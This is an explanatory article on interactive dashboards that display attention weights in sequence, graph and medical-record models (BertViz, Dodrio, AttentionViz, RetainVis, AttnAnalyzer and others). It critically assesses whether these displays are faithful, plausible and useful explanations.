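# Interactive visual tools for inspecting attention in sequence and graph neural networks, and what users can and cannot learn from them

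## What attention weights are and how dashboards display them

Many neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI systems, use a calculation called attention. It gives each part of an input (a word, a time step, a neighbouring point in a graph) an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much that part contributes to a result. These weights are easy to draw, and researchers have built interactive dashboards that show them as heatmaps, lines between words or arrows on a road map, so that people can inspect more than a model's outputs. Researchers disagree about how much people can learn about a model from these pictures.

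Sequence models take an ordered list as input, such as the words of a sentence. Graph models take a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as papers linked by citations or speed sensors linked by roads.

### From scores to a weighted sum

A network stores each input element as a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The transformer multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value. The value vector is the content that the word passes on, while queries and keys only determine how much of that content goes to each word.

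To update word *i*, the network first computes a score for every word *j*. The score is the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key (multiply them entry by entry, then add up), divided by the square root of the key's length, which keeps long vectors from producing huge scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights: it takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total of all the exponentials. Every weight lands between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. Last, the network multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results:

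$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $z_i$ is the new vector for word *i*. People say that *i* "attends to" *j* when $\alpha_{ij}$ is large. This is called self-attention because the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Models that generate text from left to right add a mask that sets the weights on later words to exactly zero.

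Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, carried the idea over to graphs. In a graph attention network (GAT), the sum for a node runs only over its neighbourhood, which in their experiments meant the nodes one edge away plus the node itself. The score also has a different form:

$$e_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[Wh_i\,\|\,Wh_j]\big),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{m\in N_i}\exp(e_{im})},\qquad h_i'=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N_i}\alpha_{ij}Wh_j\Big)$$

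The vector $h_i$ describes node *i*, $N_i$ is its neighbourhood, and $W$ is a learned matrix that all nodes share. The sign $\|$ means that two vectors are joined end to end, and a dot product with the learned vector $a$ reduces the joined vector to one number. LeakyReLU is a nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, and $\sigma$ is another simple nonlinear function. $Wh_j$ serves as the value vector.

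This formula has a side effect that anyone reading GAT weights should know about. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, pointed out that $a$ splits into one half that multiplies the target node and one half that multiplies the neighbour. The target's half adds the same amount to every neighbour's score, and neither LeakyReLU nor softmax changes the order of the scores. So within one attention calculation the ranking of neighbours depends on the neighbours alone. Two target nodes with the same neighbours must rank them identically, however different the targets are, and can differ only in how sharply the weights favour the top one. In their demonstration ten target nodes all gave their largest weight to the same neighbour. Their variant, GATv2, applies $a$ after the LeakyReLU instead of before it:

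$$e_{ij}=a^{\top}\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_i\,\|\,h_j]\big)$$

With that change, the ranking can vary from target to target. A user who sees one neighbour rank first for every target in a GAT may therefore be seeing an effect of the formula rather than anything special in the data.

### A small example

Suppose a target node has three neighbours, A, B and C, and the network predicts whether the target belongs to some class. To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out the target's own contribution and treats each neighbour's message as a single number instead of a vector. The number is positive if the message pushes the prediction toward the class and negative if it pushes away.

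| Neighbour | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight | Message | Weight × message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.79 | 6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.06 |
| B | 1.10 | 3 | 0.3 | +1.0 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.00 | 1 | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 |
| Total | | 10 | 1.0 | | +0.16 |

The result for the class is 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.16, a slight push toward it.

A heatmap of this calculation has one row of three cells, with A dark, B medium and C almost blank. A graph drawing has three edges running into the target, with A's edge twice as thick as B's and six times as thick as C's. Both pictures show the weight column of the table but not the messages.

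### Layers and heads

Real models produce far more than one row of weights. An attention head is one attention calculation with its own learned matrices, and each layer runs several heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each of the six layers of their encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, so the encoder produces 48 tables of weights for a single sentence. The network joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another matrix. Veličković and colleagues also joined the heads' outputs in the inner layers of their GAT, but averaged them in the last layer.

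Heads in the same model can do different things. In the fifth layer of the translation model, several heads linked the word "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete its phrase, while two others seemed to link the pronoun "its" to what it stood for. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) shows one head in the language model GPT-2 where every word attends to the word just before it, and another where the weights are spread almost evenly over the preceding words.

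Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers, because each layer works on the output of the one below. By the fifth layer, the vector at a word's position already contains information from other words, so a weight on that position applies to the mixture. In a graph, each extra layer extends a node's reach by one hop (one edge), so a node in a three-layer network can receive information from nodes three hops away. Transformers also add each position's input vector, unchanged, to the output of the attention step. Ordinary attention maps don't show this addition, which is called a residual connection.

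### Attention over neighbours and over time

Many graphs change. A traffic model has to weigh neighbouring roads and also past moments, and researchers have combined the two in different ways.

*Dynamic Graph Representation Learning via Self-Attention Networks* (Sankar, Wu and colleagues, 2018) divides a graph's history into snapshots. Its model first attends over each node's neighbours within every snapshot, using a variant of the GAT formula. It then attends over each node's resulting vectors across snapshots, using the transformer's formula with a mask that blocks attention to later snapshots. The user gets two sets of weights, which can be used to rank a node's neighbours at a given moment and to rank moments for a given node.

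*ST-GRAT* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2019) puts both kinds of attention into every layer of a traffic model. The model takes the last hour of speeds in twelve five-minute steps and predicts the next hour; one of the datasets came from 207 sensors on highways in and around Los Angeles. Because softmax makes the weights add up to 1, a road has to take something from its neighbourhood even when nothing there is informative. *ST-GRAT* therefore adds a sentinel, an extra entry computed from the road's own vector, which can take the unwanted weight. Removing the sentinel raised the average error on validation data only slightly, from 2.80 to 2.89. The sentinel matters more for reading the display, because weight on its column means that the model kept what it already had about the road.

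A third design, presented in *Inductive Representation Learning on Temporal Graphs* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2020), uses no snapshots. It runs one softmax over all of a node's past interactions and attaches a vector to each interaction that encodes how long ago it happened. A neighbour that interacted with the node five times can then have five weights, so a picture with one edge per neighbour would have to merge them.

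### The common display forms

The oldest and simplest display is the matrix heatmap. Each row stands for an element that receives information, each column for an element that supplies it, and a darker cell means a larger weight. The weights in each row add up to 1, but those in a column need not, and a dark column marks an element that many others draw on. In a left-to-right language model, a mask prevents each token from attending to later ones, which leaves one triangle of the matrix empty.

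For text, many tools print the sentence twice, in two columns, and draw lines or arcs from each word on the left to the words it attends to on the right. The colour of a line identifies the head, and its strength shows the weight. Vaswani and colleagues published such diagrams in the appendix to their paper, and Vig used the same layout in BertViz, an open-source tool that many researchers still use.

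A graph already has edges, so the natural way to display attention weights is to vary the edges' thickness or colour. Veličković and colleagues drew a citation network in which each edge's thickness is the sum of the weights from all eight heads in both directions, so a thick line could reflect attention in either direction. They left interpreting the weights to future work, saying that this requires knowledge of the dataset. Sequences can also be drawn as graphs. *HalluZig* (2026), which presents a method for detecting false statements by language models, shows the same weights first as a matrix and then as a graph of words with edges of varying thickness. In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026), the positions of the nodes also depend on the weights, because a layout algorithm pulls strongly connected nodes together.

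Dashboards for models with a time dimension need a grid of time steps against nodes. Jin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Visual Analytics System for Improving Attention-based Traffic Forecasting Models*, gave each road a column and each of the twelve past steps a row. Each cell shows the spatial weight multiplied by the temporal weight, so its value is not the output of any softmax. Next to the grid, a street map shows curved arrows between the selected road and the roads it attends to. A ring around the selected road fills up according to its self-reference, the attention it gives to its own past speeds.

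Less common displays include parallel coordinate plots, radial layouts and scatterplots, which *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) lists among earlier designs. *A foundation for systematic analysis of transformers and RNNs for tractography* (2026), a study of tracing nerve fibres in brain scans, uses matrices and BertViz and also colours the points along each fibre by attention weight. It rescales the weights each time to make the values easier to interpret.

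### The usual controls

Large models produce too many attention maps to fit on one screen at a readable size. BERT-Large, a language model with 24 layers of 16 heads, produces 384 for every input, by Vig's count. Dashboards therefore let users choose which maps to view. BertViz shows a grid of thumbnails, one per head, and users can click any of them to enlarge it. They can also pick a layer and some heads, or show the lines for only one word. Other tools start with a summary. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) describes an interface for artists working with a video generator. The interface first shows averages over all heads and layers, and users can then narrow the view to one layer or one head.

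Filters hide small weights. The pictures in *GAMMA-Net* (2026), another traffic model, show only edges with a weight above 0.1. Some dashboards offer a slider for the threshold, and some offer a choice of colour scale. For example, the system by Jin and colleagues can divide all values by the largest one or divide each row by its own sum.

Dashboards link their panels. In the same traffic system, hovering over a road in a table highlights it on the map and in the attention grid, and dragging a time marker along a speed chart updates both. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (2025) pairs a graph view with a bar chart of the GAT weights for the node the user selects. Most of this software is designed for experts. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), which presents a teaching tool for beginners, notes that analysis systems often require a deep background in machine learning.

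### Faithful, plausible, useful

Even if a dashboard draws every weight correctly, it may be unclear what its user has learned. It helps to separate three questions, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats as different dimensions of an explanation's quality.

An attention display is a faithful explanation to the extent that it matches what the model's output actually depends on. People's opinions of the display cannot settle whether it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that anyone able to judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will be wrong on some inputs. One common test is to erase the parts of the input that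 the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes.

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. A heatmap that darkens "terrible" in a negative film review is plausible whether or not the model used the word.

An attention display is useful if people do a task, such as finding a bug or deciding when to distrust a prediction, better with it than without it.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case to show this. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and reject the odd ones, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The case is artificial, but in real studies too, any link between how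 good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will help users, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

### Three views

The first view is that attention displays help people debug models. Its supporters, including Jin and colleagues, argue mostly from usefulness, citing specialists who used a dashboard to find bad predictions and improve the model.

Second, raw attention weights do not show why a model made a particular prediction, even when the picture is convincing. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, takes this position on faithfulness.

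The third view is that the weights are informative only after recalculation. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls raw attention at a single layer misleading and describes methods that combine the weights across layers, or with other quantities from the model, before displaying them.

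## The case for attention displays in language and event-sequence models

People build attention displays because researchers can only measure a pattern after someone has thought of it. To test whether an attention head links verbs to their objects, for example, someone must first guess that a head might do that. A display shows many weights on one screen, so a person looking for one pattern may notice another without having guessed it was there.

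Before designing *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) interviewed five machine-learning researchers as potential users. One said that visualization can "help formulate hypotheses to test", which was the first step in that person's research. Another hoped to catch models that attend to the wrong thing but still give the right answer, a fault that accuracy figures would not reveal. Three wanted to compare attention heads, partly to find ones they could remove.

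According to this argument, users can only form hypotheses from an attention display, and someone still has to test them. In most published uses of these tools, people generate hypotheses well but test them poorly.

### BertViz

BertViz dates from December 2018, and Vig described it the next year in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. Its three views show the attention pattern in a single head, the patterns across the whole model, and the calculation behind one word's attention weights.

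The head view draws lines between words for whichever layer and heads the user picks. BERT can take two sentences at once, so for that model users can also filter the view to show only lines from the first sentence to the second. Vig found heads that pick out names of people and places, match opening and closing brackets, or link subjects to verbs.

Vig also used this view to look for gender bias in GPT-2. Vig gave the model the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He", and had it continue the text. After "She", the continuation treated the nurse as the speaker. After "He", the continuation said that he asked her whether she had ever had a heart attack, which makes him the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor".

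A user could find the bias in the generated text without any display. The display adds that one particular head, out of 144 in this version of GPT-2, may be where the model determines who the pronoun refers to. Vig didn't test this by switching the head off, or changing its weights, and checking whether the continuations changed. BertViz had no controls for doing so, and Vig listed them as future work.

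The model view is a grid of thumbnails with one row per layer. Its published example is paraphrase detection, which means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Heads that connect the two sentences should matter most for this task, and the user can find them in seconds by their cross-hatched shape. The example does not show whether the model relies on those heads to detect paraphrases.

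For a word that the user selects, the neuron view shows every step in calculating the attention weights from the query and key vectors, including the entry-by-entry products behind each dot product. Vig applied it to a head whose weights fade with distance. The query vectors were nearly the same for every word except the first, so the fading hardly depended on what the words were. A handful of vector entries seemed to produce most of it. Vig suggested editing those entries to give distant words more weight, for instance when writing a scientific text instead of a children's story, but did not try it. This is the most explanatory of the three views, since it traces where the weights come from. All three leave out the value vectors, so none shows how the model then uses the weights.

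Vig acknowledged in the 2019 paper that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual predictions. The project's documentation, which Gitpedia's *BertViz* page reproduced in June 2026, includes a section on attention as explanation. It warns that attention weights do not "necessarily provide a direct explanation for predictions" and refers users who want one to saliency methods, which estimate how much each input word influences the output.

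BertViz is still available and occasionally maintained. Ecosyste.ms' *BertViz* page records no new code between August 2023 and April 2025, and then an update in January 2026. The head and model views work with most models from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, but the neuron view supports only BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019. The software slows down on long texts and large models.

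### What later tools added

An attention line to a word is hard to interpret if the user doesn't know what the vector at that word's position contains. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) warned in *exBERT* that people can misread attention for this reason or if they rely on attention alone. Their tool therefore includes a search, which borrows from the earlier translation debugger Seq2Seq-Vis. When the user clicks a word, the tool finds the 50 words with the most similar vectors in a text with grammatical labels, which was *The Wizard of Oz* in their demonstration. If most of the 50 are verbs, the vector probably encodes something verb-like.

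One example uses a sentence about a girl who runs to a pub to escape the noise of her city, with the word "escape" masked so that BERT had to infer it from the rest. In an early layer, the closest matches were mostly punctuation and words like "the". A few verbs appeared at layer 5, and from layer 6 verbs were the most common matches. By the last layer, the model's predictions included "see", "hear" and "pass".

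Users can run the same search on the output of selected heads. Hoover and colleagues found that at layer 5, attention went to a verb's direct object in 18 of the 50 matches. No single head detected direct objects, but heads 6 and 9 did so in combination, with some errors, so a user who reads heads one at a time could miss the pattern. All of this evidence comes from one sentence that the builders chose themselves, and they tested no users.

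Someone facing 144 heads also needs to know where to begin. Wang, Turko and Chau (2021), in *Dodrio*, drew the heads as a grid of circles whose colour and size summarize what each one does:

- **Blue for grammar.** The tool treats the word that receives the most attention as the head's guess about grammatical structure, and checks these guesses against a correct analysis. The score is the head's accuracy on the type of grammatical relation it gets right most often.
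- **Red for meaning.** The tool compares how much attention each word receives with how positive or negative the word is. If the dataset has no such ratings, it uses each word's estimated effect on the prediction.
- **Size for importance.** By default this is the largest weight the head gives in each sentence, averaged over the dataset.

The last score is easy to misread because it measures how concentrated a head's attention is, not how much worse the output would be without the head. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, nearly every head scored close to 1, so all the circles were the same size. Users can switch to a score based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the model is to small changes in the weights.

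In the DistilBERT grid, the circles in the later layers were paler than BERT's, which meant that those heads matched neither grammar nor sentiment well. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that the model had learned some other kind of linguistic knowledge. They said that a quantitative experiment could now check this, but they didn't run one. They also acknowledged the dispute over whether attention helps people interpret models, noted that little work had gone into evaluating tools of this kind, and said they planned a user study.

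All three tools draw attention for one sentence at a time, so anyone who spots a pattern has to check other sentences by hand. To avoid this, *AttentionViz* plots the query and key vectors from 200 sentences, about 10,000 points per head, in one scatterplot. Yeh and colleagues wanted queries and keys with a large dot product, and so a large attention weight, to appear close together.

Two adjustments bring the query and key vectors closer together without changing any attention weight. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. Multiplying all the queries by a number and dividing all the keys by it leaves the dot products unchanged. With these adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2, where −1 is a perfect inverse correlation. A projection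 then reduces the 64-dimensional vectors to two or three dimensions, which distorts the distances.

All 144 plots appear in one grid, and heads that behave alike tend to form similar shapes. Several spirals in BERT's third layer, for example, turned out to be heads in which each word attends to the next one. Other finds were less expected:

- In many GPT-2 heads, most of the attention goes to the first word of the text, whatever it is. Researchers now call such a position an attention sink.
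- GPT-2's keys were longer than its queries by 4.59 on average, while in BERT the average difference was 0.41. None of the experts could explain it. Another group's paper, published after Yeh and colleagues had noticed the gap, named runaway query and key lengths as a cause of unstable training.
- In one head of an image model, every patch of the picture attended only to itself. Yeh and colleagues then compared the head's query and key matrices and found a correlation of 0.94, so the head had learned almost the same matrix twice.

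The image-model head is probably the best example in this literature of the argument for attention displays working as intended. Someone saw an odd shape, guessed its cause, and checked the guess with a calculation that didn't depend on the picture. However, the guess was about how a head is built, not why the model gave a particular answer.

Four experts, two of them from the original five, gave feedback on the finished tool after seeing a demonstration and some of the builders' own findings. Several thought the grid of all heads was the most valuable part, and two noticed without help that GPT-2 concentrates its attention on the first word. One was sceptical about the projections and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Nobody had to complete a task, so the interviews don't show whether the tool makes anyone faster or more accurate. Yeh and colleagues call the tool exploratory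 and suggested adapting it for hypothesis testing. They had not found a good way to include value vectors.

### The parts of the model that attention maps omit

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) object in *InTraVisTo* that tools like BertViz and Dodrio do not show how much each component of a model contributes. Besides attention and the residual connection, a transformer layer has a feed-forward network that then processes each position separately, and the layer adds that network's output too. A user who sees only attention patterns can't tell which layer and position produced a given output, or whether attention contributed much to it.

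Their own tool draws a flow diagram in which the width of each stream stands for a component's share. For the attention step the share is

$$\frac{\lVert \delta_{att}\rVert}{\lVert \delta_{att}\rVert+\lVert x\rVert}$$

where $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, $\delta_{att}$ is what the attention step adds to it, and the bars denote a vector's length. A second display translates the vector at every layer and position into the word it most resembles.

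In an example from Brunello and colleagues, the language model Mistral 7B had to reverse the number 13843234. It wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping an 8 and a 3. At the position of the first wrong digit, the correct 8 appeared late in the network, in the output of a feed-forward step, but the model still wrote 3. An attention map would not have shown this. Brunello and colleagues then inserted the vector for 8 by hand at that position. The model put the two digits in the right order but added a stray 3 at the end.

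The objection seems right about how transformers are built, and the example illustrates it well. The flow diagram adds less. The feed-forward step in question had a share of 1.7%, hardly different from the others in that layer, which all had at least 1.8%. Vector length is also only a rough guide to importance, since a long vector may have little effect on the output. Brunello and colleagues chose it because experiments that swap components in and out need far more computing. They report no test with users.

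The pre-2025 tools in this section use older models, BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, for their language examples. Researchers can trace a newer model's output with *InTraVisTo* or the 2024 LM Transparency Tool, which shows the attention paths most relevant to a given result. Other recent tools are for teaching. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) presents step-by-step animations of models such as Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 for people with no technical background. Kasner and Dušek tried early versions at events for high-school students and describe the feedback as generally positive.

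### RETAIN: attention over a patient's visits

Medical records are sequences too. Each visit adds a set of codes for diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions, and a model can use the sequence of visits to predict a disease. Doctors would want to know which entries raised the predicted risk.

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *RETAIN* to answer that. It uses two recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. Both read the record backwards, from the latest visit to the first. One produces an ordinary attention weight for each visit, $\alpha_j$, and the other produces a vector, $\beta_j$, which adjusts the codes within that visit. Choi and colleagues also call this vector attention, but its entries range from −1 to 1 and don't have to add up to 1.

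The rest of the model is deliberately simple, so the final score splits exactly into one contribution per code:

$$\text{contribution of code } k \text{ in visit } j=\alpha_j\,W(\beta_j\odot e_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is the learned vector for the code, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $W$ holds the weights of the output step. If the part after $\alpha_j$ comes to +0.8 for a hypertension code and the visit's weight is 0.5, the code adds 0.4 to the score. Other codes in the same visit can lower the score. Choi and colleagues therefore caution that $\alpha$ alone shows the user which visit was influential "but not why".

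*RETAIN* was trained on records from a US health system to predict heart failure, with 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who did not. Its accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. *RETAIN* scored 0.871, the same as a standard recurrent network, so its simpler structure did not measurably reduce accuracy. Logistic regression scored 0.790.

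Choi and colleagues' evidence for interpretability comes from one patient, who had skin problems for some time and then heart trouble. The skin codes contributed little to the predicted risk of 24.7%, while the recent heart codes contributed a lot. Reversing the order of the visits lowered the predicted risk to 9.0%, and adding two heart medications to the original record lowered it to 21.7%. The medication result shows only that the model predicts a lower risk when those codes are present, though Choi and colleagues took it to suggest that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk.

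Another limit of the split into contributions is that it holds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values fixed, even though the model computes them from the record. Deleting a code changes these values too, so the score may move by more or less than the code's contribution.

### RetainVis: inspecting and editing records

Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *RetainVis*, built a dashboard with five linked views around RetainEX, their improved version of *RETAIN*. RetainEX reads the record in both directions and accounts for the time between visits. On Korean insurance records containing 1,400 different codes, it reached an AUC of 0.954 for heart failure, against 0.905 for the original *RETAIN*.

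| View | What it shows | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Every patient as a point, with patients close together if similar codes drive their predictions; charts of age, gender and predicted risk | Draw a loop around a group, or filter by any chart |
| Patient Summary | The group's average contributions over time and its top nine codes | Sort patients by a code |
| Patient List | One row per patient and one box per visit, red if the visit raised the score and blue if it lowered it | Pick a patient |
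| Patient Details | Predicted risk after each visit, with every code placed at the height of its contribution | Step through the record |
| Patient Editor | The codes in each visit along a time axis | Add or remove codes, move visits, ask for a code to count more |

The colours and heights in these views represent contributions, not raw attention weights. This matters for the wider dispute because one of the most developed attention-display tools recalculates the weights before drawing them.

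In the editor, users can test the model by adding or removing a code or changing a date, and the same model then computes a new prediction for the altered record. Users can also change the model itself by asking for a code to count more. The software then retrains part of the model, in under a second, until that code's contribution goes up.

The case study by Kwon and colleagues follows a fictitious analyst, "Jane", working with real records. She starts with 3,724 patients who had heart failure and circles a cluster of 564 with an average predicted risk of 0.97. The diseases that contribute most to these predictions are ischaemic heart disease, hypertension and cerebrovascular disease, all of which doctors already associate with heart failure. The cluster splits into three subgroups, and in one, a code from traditional Korean medicine contributes strongly, which Jane notes as something to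 investigate.

Jane then looks for patients the model missed, and finds one with a predicted risk of only 0.076. The record contains the usual warning signs, but also several injuries in May and painkillers on the next two visits. She suspects that the injuries distorted the prediction. She deletes them and the related drugs, moves some visits closer together, selects four heart-related codes to count more, and retrains the model. The predicted risk rises to 0.600.

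Finding the injuries shows what a display can do, since no standard accuracy measure would have pointed to them. But the edit does not confirm Jane's guess, because she made three changes at once, one of which was an instruction to raise the score. A fair test would have been to delete only the injuries and leave the model unchanged. The editor allows this, but the case study includes no result for it.

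A similar problem affects the claim that users can improve the model this way. With the help of medical experts, Kwon and colleagues corrected two misclassified patients, after which the average predicted risk in a test dataset rose from 0.812 to 0.814. They describe this as better performance, but a higher average risk doesn't by itself show that the predictions are more accurate, and they give no accuracy figures from before and after the retraining.

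Medical experts helped design the tool and co-authored the paper. The paper reports feedback from two experts, who were less enthusiastic than the tool's builders had expected. One said that contribution scores give doctors one more thing to check, which could slow decisions instead of helping. The other found some of the charts unintuitive and hard to interpret at first sight. Both would have preferred a system that highlights a few things worth discussing and shows its reasons only on request. Kwon and colleagues concluded that the full dashboard suits researchers and that clinicians may need a simpler version. They also said that nobody had yet tested whether the tool's features help people solve problems, which would take a controlled user study or the long-term trial with health professionals that they hoped to run.

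## The case for attention displays over road networks and changing graphs

Traffic forecasting suits attention displays because the actual traffic conditions are known within the hour. A user can see which road the model got wrong, when and by how much, and then look at the attention weights behind that forecast. Jin and colleagues designed their traffic dashboard, AttnAnalyzer, for this kind of diagnosis. Unlike most builders of such tools, they also changed the model's attention and measured the effect on its errors.

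### The traffic model

The AttnAnalyzer dashboard displays attention weights from ST-GRAT, the traffic model by Park and colleagues. Seungmin Jin worked on both the dashboard and the model.

ST-GRAT has an encoder, which reads the past speeds, and a decoder, which produces the forecast. Each has four layers. An encoder layer works in three steps:

1. Spatial attention updates each road's vector with a weighted sum over roads up to two edges away, separately for each of the twelve time steps.
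2. Temporal attention takes the twelve resulting vectors for a road and combines them across time.
3. A feed-forward network processes each vector on its own.

Two of the four spatial heads in each layer cover roads that bring traffic to the target road, and the other two cover roads that take traffic away from it. The score for a neighbouring road has an extra term compared with the ordinary transformer formula:

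$$e_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+P_{ij}$$

The term $P_{ij}$ depends on the layout of the road network and a few learned parameters, not on current speeds. A road may therefore get a large weight at all hours because of its position on the map rather than the traffic.

The model is less accurate when speeds change abruptly. On the Los Angeles data, its average error was 3.03 miles per hour, slightly lower than the 3.09 of the best rival that Park and colleagues tested. In congested periods with rapid speed changes, its error rose to 7.81, compared with 8.22 for the best rival. Those periods would be a sensible place to start debugging the model.

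### What the attention grid shows

In AttnAnalyzer's grid of roads against past time steps, each cell multiplies a spatial weight by a temporal one. For a selected road *i*, the cell for road *j* at step *t* is

$$M_i(t,j)=\tau_i(t)\,s_i(t,j)$$

Here $s_i(t,j)$ is the spatial weight that road *i* gives to road *j* at step *t*, and $\tau_i(t)$ is the temporal weight on that step. There is a good reason to multiply them. Spatial attention produces the sum $\sum_j s_i(t,j)\,v_j(t)$ at each step, where $v_j(t)$ is the value vector of road *j*. Temporal attention then adds up these sums with the weights $\tau_i(t)$, which gives

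$$\sum_t \tau_i(t)\sum_j s_i(t,j)\,v_j(t)=\sum_{t,j} M_i(t,j)\,v_j(t)$$

So in a stripped-down layer, the cell is exactly the number that multiplies what road *j* passed on at step *t*.

Multiplying the spatial and temporal weights also means that a cell can be pale because either one is low. Suppose a neighbour has a spatial weight of 0.9 at a step 50 minutes ago, but that step has a temporal weight of 0.02. The cell shows 0.018. Another neighbour, with a spatial weight of 0.2 at a step whose temporal weight is 0.5, shows 0.10 and looks more than five times as important, though it received far less of the spatial attention at its own time step.

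The grid shows none of the steps that the full ST-GRAT model adds to the stripped-down layer, and it doesn't show the value vectors either. After spatial attention, ST-GRAT joins the outputs of all four heads and multiplies them by a matrix, so temporal attention receives only their combination. Residual connections carry each road's own vector around both attention steps. A feed-forward network comes next, then further layers, and then a decoder with its own spatial attention and two kinds of temporal attention. Methods that score whole paths through a network try to account for more of these steps.

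The residual connections matter especially for the ring that shows self-reference. They carry the road's own vector to the next step unchanged, so the model may have used it heavily even when the ring is nearly empty.

Besides the street map with its arrows, the dashboard has line charts that compare speeds with forecasts, and a view that clusters attention heads so that users need not go through them one at a time. It also calculates how roads depend on each other from the speed records alone. Dynamic time warping measures how similar two speed curves are when one may lag behind or stretch relative to the other. A Granger causality test checks whether one road's past speeds improve a forecast of a second road's speeds beyond what the second road's own past allows. Users can then compare where the model attends with where useful information seems to be.

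### Road 113 in Ulsan

Jin and colleagues demonstrate the dashboard through a fictional analyst named Jane, like the one in *RetainVis*. One of her cases is road 113 in Ulsan, South Korea.

When the forecast for road 113 was good, the display showed strong self-reference. When the road's speed jumped and the forecast missed it, the attention was scattered over many roads. Jane then found that the speed of road 112 had changed earlier. That change could have served as a warning, but the model gave road 112 little attention.

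This is a better diagnosis than an error figure could provide, because it identifies a moment, a pattern and a missing source of information, and an engineer could act on any of them. But each part of the diagnosis could also be explained another way.

Self-reference and forecast accuracy could rise and fall together even if scattered attention did no harm. When traffic is steady, a road's last few speeds already make a good forecast, so a model would have good reason to attend to them. When speed jumps, the forecast is hard whatever the model attends to. Comparing equally sudden jumps, some with high self-reference and some with low, would help show whether scattered attention itself makes forecasts worse.

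The small weight on road 112 is more specific and so more interesting, but it does not mean that information from road 112 failed to reach road 113. After one layer, the vectors of nearby roads already contain some information from their own neighbours, so information from road 112 could have reached road 113 through a third road. The speed records can show that road 112 would have been a useful predictor, but not whether the model lacked its information. The direct test would be to raise the weight on road 112 at that moment, leave the rest of the pattern as intact as possible, and see whether the forecast improves.

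### Los Angeles

Park and colleagues had already examined ST-GRAT's attention on the Los Angeles highways, and their main example shows the opposite. They followed sensor 115 on the afternoon of June 20, 2012. Traffic there began to slow at 16:50 and recovered at about 19:35.

In light traffic the model attended mostly to six sensors. As congestion built up, two of them lost attention and others gained it, especially sensors 145 and 201. Park and colleagues checked sensor 145's speed record and found that its changes tended to come about 30 minutes before those of sensor 115. Here the model attended to a road that gave early warning, which it failed to do for road 113 in Ulsan. So ST-GRAT does not generally neglect such roads, and the neglect Jane found may come from the Ulsan data, that particular training run or something about road 113.

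Park and colleagues also argued that the model attended to sensors whose speeds correlate with those of sensor 115. The correlations were 0.59 for sensor 145 and 0.56 for sensor 201, although one is 0.9 miles away and the other 7.64. Attention matches correlation less closely than it appears from these two sensors, because Park and colleagues later report a correlation of 0.59 for sensor 168 too, but it received less attention than either during the congestion.

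When the road cleared, two heads put much of their weight on the sentinel, the extra entry that lets a road keep the information it already has. The temporal weights were spread evenly in free-flowing traffic but split into two blocks during congestion, one for the steps before the slowdown and one for the steps after it began. Park and colleagues suggested that the model was accounting for two possible futures, continued congestion and recovery. The heatmap is consistent with this explanation, but it would look the same if each time step attended to steps with similar speeds.

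Two of their other findings are based on data from more than one road. For 144 sensors where traffic was moving at under 30 miles per hour, they measured the distance to the farthest sensor that each attended to. This distance was significantly shorter, in the statistical sense, at 6 p.m., in congestion, than at 6 a.m. (The paper gives the averages as 326 and 414 miles, which cannot be right for highways in one county, so only the direction of the difference is usable.) This establishes that attention shifts toward nearby roads in heavy traffic, but not whether the forecasts depend on the shift.

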